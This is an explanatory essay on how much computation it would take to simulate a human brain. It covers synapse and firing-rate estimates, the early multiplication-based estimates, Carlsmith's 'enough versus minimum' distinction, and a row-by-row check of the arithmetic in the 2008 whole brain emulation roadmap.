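# How much computation it takes to simulate a human brain, and how much biological detail behaviour requires

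## What is being counted: neurons, synapses and operations per second

The human brain turns signals from the senses into speech and movement on about 20 watts. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers have tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work, or to simulate the brain itself. The earlier estimates collected in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) start at about 10^12 operations per second (a one followed by twelve zeros), which is less than a home computer manages today. At the high end, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) gives 10^43 for a model that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

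Uncertain measurements explain only a few of those thirty-one powers of ten. Most of the rest comes from choices about what the computer has to reproduce and how much of the brain's biology a model must include to do so. Understanding these choices requires some neurobiology. The material below is from textbooks, and Carlsmith regards it as basically settled, though much else in neuroscience is still open.

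### From one neuron to the next

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It has a cell body, branching extensions (the dendrites) that receive most of the incoming signals, and one long extension (the axon) that carries signals away. The far end of the axon splits into many branches. Each branch ends at a junction with another cell, usually on a dendrite. This junction is called a synapse, and a very thin gap separates the two cells there.

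Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep sodium, potassium and chloride ions at different concentrations inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins that let particular ions through when they open. Some of these channels open when the voltage reaches a threshold. Ions then flow in, and the voltage jumps and falls back within about a millisecond, in a pulse called a spike or action potential.

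The spike travels down the axon to its endings, where it opens channels that let in calcium. The calcium can make small sacs inside the ending merge with the membrane and release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into the gap. The neurotransmitter drifts across and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron, which opens ion channels there. This shifts the neuron's voltage slightly, towards the threshold if the synapse is excitatory and away from it if the synapse is inhibitory. When enough excitatory shifts coincide, the receiving neuron crosses its threshold and fires its own spike.

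Modellers often reduce everything that happens at a synapse to one number, the synaptic weight, which is the expected size and direction of the voltage shift that one arriving spike causes. This leaves out some detail. The probability that a spike releases neurotransmitter is below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others, and the effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over some milliseconds. The weight also changes, depending partly on how active the two neurons have recently been. Neuroscientists call this synaptic plasticity, and it is a large part of what they mean by learning at the level of cells. Neurons also adjust how readily they respond to input, and over longer periods they grow new synapses and lose old ones.

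Other signals bypass this route. Some neurons release neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of cells respond. At electrical synapses, current passes directly between two cells without a neurotransmitter. Biologists long thought that glia, the brain's main non-neuronal cells, mostly supported and maintained neurons, but some evidence suggests that they also help process information. Anyone who estimates the brain's computing needs by counting spikes at synapses has to argue that simulating these other processes would add comparatively little computation.

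### How many cells, and how often they fire

The neuron count is the most certain number in this subject. Carlsmith takes it from Azevedo and colleagues, who estimated in 2009 that the adult male human brain has 86.1 billion neurons, give or take 8.1 billion, and a nearly equal number of other cells. Synapses are harder to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and because they start to decay shortly after death. Most estimates give the average neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain. Uncertainty about what a synapse does adds to this tenfold uncertainty in the count.

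The average firing rate is even less certain. Some human cortical neurons can fire more than 300 times a second in a laboratory slice, but recordings from living animals mostly fall between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. The experts whom Carlsmith consulted tended to assume 1 to 10. Recordings are biased towards active neurons, because researchers find cells by detecting their spikes and tend to miss those that rarely fire. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are close to silent.

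Energy offers a way round the problem, because a cell pays for each spike whether or not anyone records it. Every spike lets sodium into the cell, and the membrane pumps have to push it out again, using up ATP, the molecule that cells burn as fuel. If one knows how much ATP the tissue has available for spiking, and how much one spike costs, the average rate follows:

average rate = energy available for spikes per second ÷ (number of neurons × energy per spike)

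*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses an energy budget to estimate how often neurons fire in the human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It starts from Attwell and Laughlin's budget for rat neurons and scales it up, because human cortical neurons are larger and make more synapses. The resulting average is 0.16 spikes per second, or one spike per neuron about every six seconds. With parameters that all tend to underestimate the energy a spike uses, the rate rises only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body does. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) also concludes that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike a second.

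The energy argument seems better evidence than the recordings because it does not depend on which cells an electrode happens to find. However, the energy used per human spike is extrapolated from rats, and the result covers only the cortex. Some cells elsewhere, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, are known to fire often. Carlsmith gives the energy argument the most weight and uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second for the whole brain. If the true average were 10, Lennie's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred. Multiplying Carlsmith's rates by the synapse count gives between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

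### Operations per second, memory and the movement of data

Comparing a brain with a computer requires a unit of computing work, and most recent estimates use the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A floating-point number is stored much like a number in scientific notation, as a set of significant digits and an exponent. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these done per second. Using this unit assumes only that enough arithmetic could do the neurons' job, not that neurons themselves do arithmetic.

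Live Science's *Chinese supercomputer leapfrogs best US machines to be ranked world's fastest* puts a home computer at roughly 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The speed of the specialised chips that run AI systems depends heavily on how many bits the chip uses for each number. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin processor at 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s for 64-bit numbers, the usual format in scientific work, 4 × 10^15 for 16-bit numbers and 1.75 × 10^16 for 8-bit numbers. The headline figure of 5 × 10^16 is for 4-bit numbers and assumes data with many zeros that the chip can skip. These speeds differ more than a thousandfold, and which one applies to a brain model depends on how precisely the model has to represent the strength of a synapse.

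The fastest machine on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is LineShine in Shenzhen. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it sustained 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic on the High Performance Linpack test, about 80% of its theoretical peak. Linpack involves solving a huge, dense set of linear equations, which keeps the processors well supplied with data. TOP500 also ranks LineShine first on a companion test, HPCG, with 22.00 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1% of its Linpack score. Most of the entries in HPCG's equations are zero, and the machine spends much of its time fetching data. Simulating a network in which each neuron connects to a few thousand of 86 billion others is probably more like HPCG than Linpack.

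Memory is a separate requirement from computation. By a rough estimate, a model that stores only one byte per synapse needs 100 to 1,000 terabytes, which would fill between about 350 and 3,500 Rubin processors with 288 gigabytes each. But if each spike arriving at a synapse took a single operation, the model would need at most 10^15 FLOP/s, which one such processor can supply.

Memory speed is a further limit. The same processor reads its memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, so reading all of it once takes 15 milliseconds. A simulation that updates every stored synapse each millisecond, as some do, would need memory fifteen times faster. In the time it takes to fetch one byte, the chip could do about 900 operations on 8-bit numbers, so a model that does only one or two operations per synapse leaves most of the chip idle.

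These limits have already affected real simulations. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of a brain simulation, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, ahead of raw processing speed. Most estimates nonetheless cover only FLOP/s. Carlsmith explicitly assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate, and warns that the totals therefore don't show which actual computers would be sufficient.

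### The early estimates and what they share

John von Neumann, one of the designers of the first electronic computers, made an early estimate in a 1958 book. He estimated that a nerve cell takes in about 14 distinct impressions per second and multiplied this by 10^10 cells to get roughly 10^11 bits per second. He did not count synapses. Thirty years later, the roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the work done by the retina. In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle set out the method that most later writers followed, which multiplies the number of synapses by how often a signal reaches each one and counts every arrival as one operation.

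Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both used such figures to predict when affordable hardware would equal the brain, though both recognised that hardware would not be enough without the right software. Merkle, Kurzweil, the chip designer Carver Mead, the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark all multiplied the number of synapses by the firing rate. The table gives their inputs as Carlsmith quotes them.

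| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Stated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 synapse operations per second |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 10^16 "complex operations" per second |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 bits per second, or about 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 10^17 operations per second, at 5 bits per signal |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second |
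| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 FLOP/s |

Five of the six results lie between 10^15 and 10^17, but their agreement is weak evidence for that range. Some of the closeness is accidental. Kurzweil uses a tenth of Merkle's synapse count but twenty times the firing rate, so the products nearly match. Mead's inputs multiply to 10^17, ten times the stated result, and Carlsmith notes that something in that estimate appears to be wrong. The results are also in different units (bits, "complex operations" and FLOPs). All but one of the firing rates are well above what the energy argument allows. At one spike per second instead of 200, Kurzweil's total falls to 10^14.

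A more serious problem is that all six estimates assume, without testing it, that a spike's arrival at a synapse is the right thing to count and that one operation, or a few bits, is enough to represent it. If that is wrong, all six are wrong. Kurzweil's later work shows how much the result depends on this assumption. In 2005 he allowed 1,000 calculations for each arriving spike, to cover the way signals interact inside dendrites, and his upper bound for simulating a human personality came out at 10^19 calculations per second. Merkle made a partly independent check based on the energy a spike dissipates as it travels along the axon, and got about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second. That supports the rough number of events but does not show how much computation each one requires.

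Three longer studies have since tried to do better. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote theirs after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where neuroscientists, computer scientists and others discussed what it would take to scan a particular brain and build software that behaves in essentially the same way. They estimated the computation needed at several levels of biological detail. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI systems might match human abilities. He consulted more than 30 experts and asked how much computation would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress in recording, mapping and simulating the nervous systems of five species, from a worm to humans. Their review, published seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom's study, still lists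 which biological details a faithful model needs as an unresolved question.

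## Deciding what the simulation has to reproduce

Suppose a computer has to answer questions for an hour in place of Ruth, a retired bus driver. It might only have to answer as well as a person would, or enough like Ruth to convince her family, or in the exact words she would have used. These tasks could need very different amounts of computation, so a figure in FLOP/s means little unless its author specifies the task.

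### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom start from the distinction in computer science between a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, and an emulation, which also reproduces its internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. Software that emulates an old computer, for example, copies the contents of its memory and what the processor does with them. It leaves out the voltages inside the chips, because simulating them would take far more computation and would hardly ever change what the user sees.

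They also give a strict version. Let x be the state of the original system, I its inputs and O its outputs, and let the rules f and g say how the state changes and what the system puts out:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state, it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs. It emulates the first if it also follows the same rule f once the states of the two systems are matched.

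For Ruth, the distinction matters most with questions that nobody has tried. A simulation may match her on every test and still differ from her on the next question, because it reaches its answers in a different way. Language models that imitate individuals are an example, since they are built to resemble a person without modelling a brain. An emulation should match her on new questions too, but only if it reproduces the workings that matter. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is at least one level of detail below which a model can ignore individual events, but they leave open where it lies. They also allow that an emulation might use different levels in different parts of the brain.

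Their list of success criteria runs from an inventory of parts to the survival of the original person.

| Criterion | What the project has to achieve |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of all objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2. Brain database | A database that links the objects in the scan to the parts list |
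| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model with the same basic kinds of activity as a brain, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
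| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

The first three entries are milestones rather than emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom set the last three aside as too hard to define or test, although 6a has a behavioural version, the personalised Turing test. In this test, people who know Ruth question both her and the emulation, and the emulation passes if they can't tell its answers from hers.

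A species-generic emulation would be a complete human being, but not any particular person. Turning it into Ruth requires data about her brain and perhaps a finer level of detail. At the 2007 Oxford workshop, John Fiala argued that capturing an individual takes at least a model of spiking neurons, while other participants thought the model would also need the electrical state of the cell membranes. The criterion for an individual emulation is weaker than it sounds, because part of it only requires the emulation to be more like Ruth than like anyone else. A confused and forgetful copy could meet that part, which is presumably why the criterion also mentions memories and skills.

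### Three ways to stand in for Ruth

Carlsmith asks only how much computation it takes to do the tasks that a human brain can do. He defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. This definition excludes consciousness and personal identity unless they consist only of inputs and outputs. The computation has to be enough for each task individually, but not for a single system that has mastered every human skill. By this standard, a good answer about bus timetables counts as a success even if the person whose brain is being simulated would have got it wrong.

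To behave like Ruth, the computer has to make the same mistakes, tell her stories and lose patience when she would. This may not take many more operations per second than a generic human model, but it requires information about Ruth, which has to come from her brain or from a record of her life.

Repeating her exact words is a different kind of problem. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow until they dominate its behaviour. If an initial error δ₀ grows exponentially at a rate λ, a copy stays within a tolerance ε of the original for a time of about

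T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(ε/δ₀)

Because of the logarithm, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely only adds a fixed amount to T. If errors grow quickly, an hour of agreement would need an impossibly precise scan. Small differences in a brain can also affect what an animal does. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions.

Even a perfect scan would not be enough, because the brain is noisy. Whether a given spike releases neurotransmitter depends partly on chance, so if Ruth could start the hour again from the same state, she would probably not use the same words. It would be odd to require a copy to do so. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that the emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original under the same noise or chaos. They suggest that a model could do this if its errors were smaller than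 the brain's own noise, because its behaviour would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

This greatly reduces the computation needed, because the model can draw random events with the right statistics instead of working out how each one happened. It also makes success harder to check. Ruth has only one answer to where she was born, but she could describe her first day at work in countless ways, and an hour with her gives only one sample from that range. A fair test would have to compare how much the emulation differs from Ruth with how much Ruth herself varies from day to day.

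### A budget that is enough, and the least that would do

Many writers give a number of FLOP/s that is "equivalent to the human brain". Carlsmith finds four things that they might mean:

- **The FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method.** This is clear enough, but studying the brain can't easily reveal it, because the brain is only one example of a system that does them.
- **The FLOP/s needed to do the tasks in a brain-like way.** Someone then has to say how brain-like, and it is hard to find an answer that isn't arbitrary.
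- **The FLOP/s needed by a system that people could actually find.** This depends on what engineering and training can produce, which is a large question in itself.
- **A rating for the brain of the kind that computers have.** Carlsmith thinks that this either turns into one of the first two meanings or raises new problems of its own.

His own question is more modest, and he explains it with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river where the only existing bridge is steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, you might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough. You still wouldn't know the minimum, since a better design might need far fewer. It also makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

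Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed. He notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than to show that less would not be.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought that the computation needed to match the brain's abilities might be fairly close to the amount the brain's own methods use. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he expected that for at least one of the brain's many tasks, on some inputs, the brain's method uses a large share of its resources and is within a factor of ten or a hundred of the most efficient method possible. If so, no computer could match the brain on everything with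 much less computation than the brain's own methods use. He compared the brain to a 1960s computer, which was slow but had some methods, such as those for sorting a list, that were already close to the best possible.

The argument has some force because humans can do a wide range of tasks and only one of them has to fit. But Christiano did not name one, and Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. The argument also depends on matching the brain over the full range of inputs it could meet. One hour of questions for Ruth is a much narrower test, and a computer might pass it with far less computation.

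Christiano doubted that requiring a simulation to use brain-like methods would change the estimates much, since any computing system can be described at many levels. A model that divides its work between two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, is brain-like in a sense, and it can do everything else in whatever way takes the least computation. To avoid requiring too much, he proposed testing any rule for counting a system's FLOP/s on a computer chip. The rule should give 10^14 FLOP/s for a chip that does 10^14, even though simulating all its transistors would take vastly more.

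Later writers who needed a single number have often treated an amount of computation that is enough as the amount that is necessary. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes Carlsmith's estimate to be that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. It raises this about thirtyfold, to 10^24 FLOP a year, on the grounds that the brain is known to be highly efficient, and uses the result as the minimum for running AI on the hardest tasks, with a hundredfold margin either way. Carlsmith's figure, however, was for an amount that was probably enough, not a minimum. Real AI systems may well be less efficient than brains, but that depends on what engineers can find, and Carlsmith's estimate is not evidence for it.

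The change matters just as much when the number is used as a divisor. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, describes 10^15 FLOP/s as the amount needed to replicate the brain's competence in a brain-like way, and uses it as one of several benchmarks for how many digital minds the world's computers could run. If 10^24 FLOP/s were available, dividing by 10^15 would give a billion minds. The computers could run at least that many if 10^15 is enough for one mind and other resources permit, but at most that many if 10^15 is the least that one mind needs.

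Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, take Carlsmith to be estimating how much computation the brain performs. They think his lower figures are far too small, mainly because they believe real neurons do much more than his simpler models allow, and they put the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They use this range as their best guide to what human-level AI would need, with an 80% chance that the true requirement is within a factor of 10,000 either way. If they are right about neurons, copying how the brain works would take more computation than Carlsmith's lower figures, but doing the brain's tasks might not, because another method could need much less.

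*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) measures the computing capacity of whole civilisations in "brain-equivalents" of 10^16 FLOP/s. It uses this figure only as a unit and does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a human mind, so it does not have to decide what a simulation must reproduce.

### How long it runs, and where it starts

The total computation is the rate in FLOP/s multiplied by the length of time simulated. At 10^15 FLOP/s, simulating Ruth's hour takes 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list, does that much arithmetic in under two seconds on the Linpack test. A home computer at 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s would need a little over eight days, if it had the memory, and the questioner would wait over three minutes for each second of Ruth's time. Most estimates in FLOP/s rest on the unstated assumption that the simulation has to run in real time.

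Thirty years at the same rate comes to 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP. LineShine could do that in about five days at its Linpack speed, but a brain simulation would probably run much slower.

The length of the run also affects what the model has to contain. Ruth grows few new synapses in an hour, so a model of that hour might leave such slow changes out. But she has to remember at the end what the questioner asked at the start, and it is unclear how much of that memory depends on changes in her synapses and how much on continuing activity. A model whose synapses never changed might get through the conversation but fail to recognise the questioner the next day. A thirty-year simulation has to include learning, and an error in the learning rule too small to notice in an hour could gradually erase her memories.

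If the project starts from a scan of Ruth as an adult, the scan already reflects her past, and the computer only has to simulate the hour. That doesn't include the computation needed to build the model. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers often have to fit or train a brain model on experimental data before they can run it, and that this can take a lot of computation. Training an artificial system can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

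Starting the simulation from birth would avoid the adult scan, but the computer would have to run all the years of learning and supply the experiences. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that about 10^8 bits per second reach the brain from the senses, or around 5 × 10^16 bits over thirty years of sixteen-hour days. Nobody has a record of everything Ruth saw and heard, so the result would be a different person.

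AI forecasts also use this calculation. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used the computation in one human lifetime as the lowest of several estimates of what training a human-level AI might take. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that her estimates ranged from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. They think a human lifetime is the right basis, but they calculate about 10^30 FLOP for it. The millionfold difference from 10^24 comes entirely from their higher figure for the brain's rate of computation.

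Cotra pointed out that evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so an estimate based on one lifetime's computation may leave out most of the computation required. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that the genome holds only billions of bits, which they consider too few to carry the results of so much earlier computation. But a short message, such as a password, can take a great deal of computation to find, so the genome's size doesn't show how much computation evolution needed.

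### A body and somewhere to be

The computer barely needs to model Ruth's body if she answers by typing, but it has to model much more if she is to sit in a room, look at the questioner and speak. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body or environment, which gives the emulation enough of the right signals to function, from a convincing one, which feels nearly or wholly like the real thing.

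An adequate body takes little computation to simulate. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* cites a model with 200 rigid bones and muscles to move them that already ran on an ordinary workstation. For a more realistic body, it starts from a simulation of 30 arm muscles as soft tissue, which took four minutes of computing per frame on a single processor. Scaling this up to the body's roughly 600 muscles gives about 100 TFLOP/s, or 10^14 FLOP/s.

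Simulating the surroundings takes more computation, mostly for vision. One estimate is that generating lifelike images at 30 frames a second takes 518 to 1,037 TFLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom think this may be too high, because it covers complete pictures, while the eye needs fine detail only at the centre of its gaze. Simulating sound in a small room takes up to 16 TFLOP/s. They estimate several hundred TFLOP/s for all the senses together.

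They call this a minuscule fraction of what the brain would need, which is true at the levels of biological detail they had in mind. But if the brain needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, simulating a convincing room and a realistic body would add about half as much again. Carlsmith's figure excludes this extra computation because, for tasks that need a body, he counts only the brain's part.

### Koene's objection

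Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and was part of the group that met in Oxford, thinks the resulting report skipped the central problem. In a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, he said it was not a roadmap because it gave no concrete plan for making emulation possible and feasible. The report dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs.

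Koene's method is to choose a part of the brain, decide which of its signals matter, and find a function that turns its inputs into its outputs. For a computer chip, the signals that matter are ones and zeros, and one can ignore the heat it gives off. His main example from the brain is Ted Berger's work on an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Berger used Volterra expansions, formulas that predict a component's output from its recent inputs taken singly, then in pairs, then in larger groups. The computation such a formula needs depends on how far back its inputs go and how large the groups are. With 100 past time steps, there are 100 single inputs but about 5,000 pairs.

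With this method, the level of detail can differ from one box to the next. Koene guessed that the timing and pattern of spikes would often be enough, but that some places would need more detail, for instance to tell different types of synaptic receptor apart. He called this strictly a hunch. He didn't think infinite precision was necessary, just as it isn't in a digital music recording. He also pointed out that the brain has ways of making its activity predictable, such as having groups of neurons carry the same signal.

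His criticism is a little too harsh. Sandberg and Bostrom do say that inferring what neurons and synapses do from their structure needs a major research effort, but they don't explain how to do it. Koene's approach is also limited, because a function that fits all the recorded signals may still fail on inputs that didn't occur during the recording. The inside of each box is therefore only a simulation, even if the connections between the boxes are faithful. He proposed testing the idea on a small piece of tissue by dividing it into parts, identifying what each part does, and checking whether the parts together reproduce the behaviour of the whole.

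His view implies that a scan of the structure of Ruth's brain would probably not be enough, and that someone would also have to record activity in living brains. It also implies that nobody can know how much computation the simulation needs until this work is done, because the computer would run whatever functions the recordings revealed. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't have those functions, so they could only assume a level of detail and estimate the computation needed to simulate everything at that level.

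## Pricing each level of biological detail: the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation for each level of detail by multiplying three numbers:

FLOP/s = number of entities × FLOP per entity per time step × time steps per second

An entity is the smallest kind of object the model tracks, such as a synapse or a molecule. The computer calculates how every entity changes over a short time step, then repeats the calculation for the next step. The simplest model for which the roadmap gives a total simulates signals between groups of neurons, averaging over the individual cells. The roadmap assumes 10^13 connections between groups, one FLOP per connection per step and 100 steps a second, which comes to 10^15 FLOP/s. Memory is the number of entities multiplied by the bytes each one needs, so at five bytes per connection the same model takes 50 terabytes.

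John Fiala proposed a hierarchy of levels at the 2007 workshop in Oxford, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds more detail.

| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate |
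| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3. Analog network population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Single neurons, their spikes and the changing state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
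| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position and speed of every molecule | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 |
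| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate | no estimate |

The gaps at the top of the table have a different cause from the gap at the bottom. To run a level 1 model, someone has to know what each part of the brain computes, and nobody does. Levels further down the table require less of this knowledge but more computation. At level 10, the mechanics are well understood, but simulating them takes an enormous amount of computation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the computation for level 11 might be fundamentally infeasible.

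The table estimates how much computation each level requires, but it can't show which level a brain model needs. That depends on where the brain has scale separation, which lets a model ignore individual small-scale events. Physicists can predict how a laser beam builds up and fades without tracking each atom because lasers have scale separation, but turbulent water does not. In the brain, one candidate is the synapse, where a simple rule for its effect on signals might replace a detailed model of its chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no level where scale separation occurs.

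### Working the rows through

The factors behind the FLOP/s column show how much each total depends on a few round numbers.

| Level | Entities | FLOP per entity | Steps per second | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^19 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
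| 6. Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8. Protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^21 states and locations | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The roadmap gives a total of 10^18 FLOPS for the spiking network, but Carlsmith noticed that the figures in its table multiply to 10^19. The printed total would be correct for one FLOP per connection, but the table lists ten.

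A larger doubt about this row is whether every synapse needs a calculation at every step. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom quote a formula from a 2007 review of neural simulators by Brette and colleagues. For N neurons with p synapses each, firing F times a second, and time steps of length dt, the work per simulated second is about

c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

where c_U is the cost of updating one neuron and c_P the cost of passing one spike across one synapse. With 10^11 neurons, 10,000 synapses each, one spike a second and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each half of the formula comes to 10^15 events per second. At ten FLOPs an event, the total is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 500 times less than 10^19. The saving arises because the formula has an event-driven cost for synapses: it charges for them only when a spike arrives. Charging at every step makes sense if something at the synapse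 keeps changing in a way that the computer can't work out afterwards. For simple spiking models, Sandberg and Bostrom themselves note, it can calculate exactly what happened between two spikes. Their spiking row therefore looks too high for those models, even at the printed 10^18.

The electrophysiology row has the opposite problem. It uses compartment models, which divide each neuron into many electrically connected pieces. The roadmap's table gives 1,000 FLOP per compartment per millisecond, close to Eugene Izhikevich's count of 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a 1952 description of how ion channels produce a spike. But the row has ten time steps per millisecond, and its total of 10^22 FLOP/s counts the full 1,000 FLOP at every step. Counting 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, as the table states, gives 10^21 FLOP/s. The roadmap's appendix gives only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the same kind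 of model, because it uses the FLOP count for one millisecond as the count for a whole second.

With the spiking row at 10^19 and the electrophysiology row at 10^21, the gap between them shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to 100.

The roadmap also overstates the increase in computation at the next step down, from electrophysiology to the metabolome. In the electrophysiology row, each compartment has about ten state variables (numbers the computer has to keep updating, such as the voltage), and 1,000 FLOP covers all ten. In the metabolome row, 1,000 FLOP covers only one variable, the concentration of one chemical. If the roadmap counted variables in both rows, the increase would be a factor of 100 instead of 1,000.

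Sandberg and Bostrom call their numbers "quite debatable" and didn't think a factor of ten mattered much, since they expected hardware to make up the difference in about five years. That margin of error is reasonable for estimating a rough date, but less so when later writers take 10^18 or 10^22 from the table as the computation that a brain model requires.

Those writers also quote different ranges. Zanichelli and colleagues give the roadmap's estimates as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which covers levels 3 to 9 and leaves out single molecules. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites the roadmap and a later paper for a range of 10^15 to 10^17. Of the roadmap's levels, only the population model falls inside that range, but so do several of the older estimates in its appendix.

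Zanichelli and colleagues give a storage range of 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits, but the upper figure repeats an error in the same appendix. It is for a model with 10^15 compartments at 14 bytes each, which would need 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The roadmap's main storage table ranges from about 4 × 10^14 bits at level 3 to 8 × 10^21 at level 9.

### What makes the lower levels so expensive

The total computation required rises by 28 powers of ten from the population model to the model of single molecules. The larger number of entities accounts for 12 of these, the additional arithmetic per entity for 3, and the shorter time steps for 13.

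A time step has to be short compared with the fastest process in the model. If it is too long, the simulation skips the process or errors grow until the results are meaningless. The average activity of a group of neurons changes slowly enough for steps of 10 milliseconds. Single spikes need finer steps, because some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of under 5 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it cautious to assume steps below 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds for spike timing, and their spiking row uses 1 millisecond. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so they assume 10,000 steps a second for electrophysiology. A model that follows individual channels and enzymes needs steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter.

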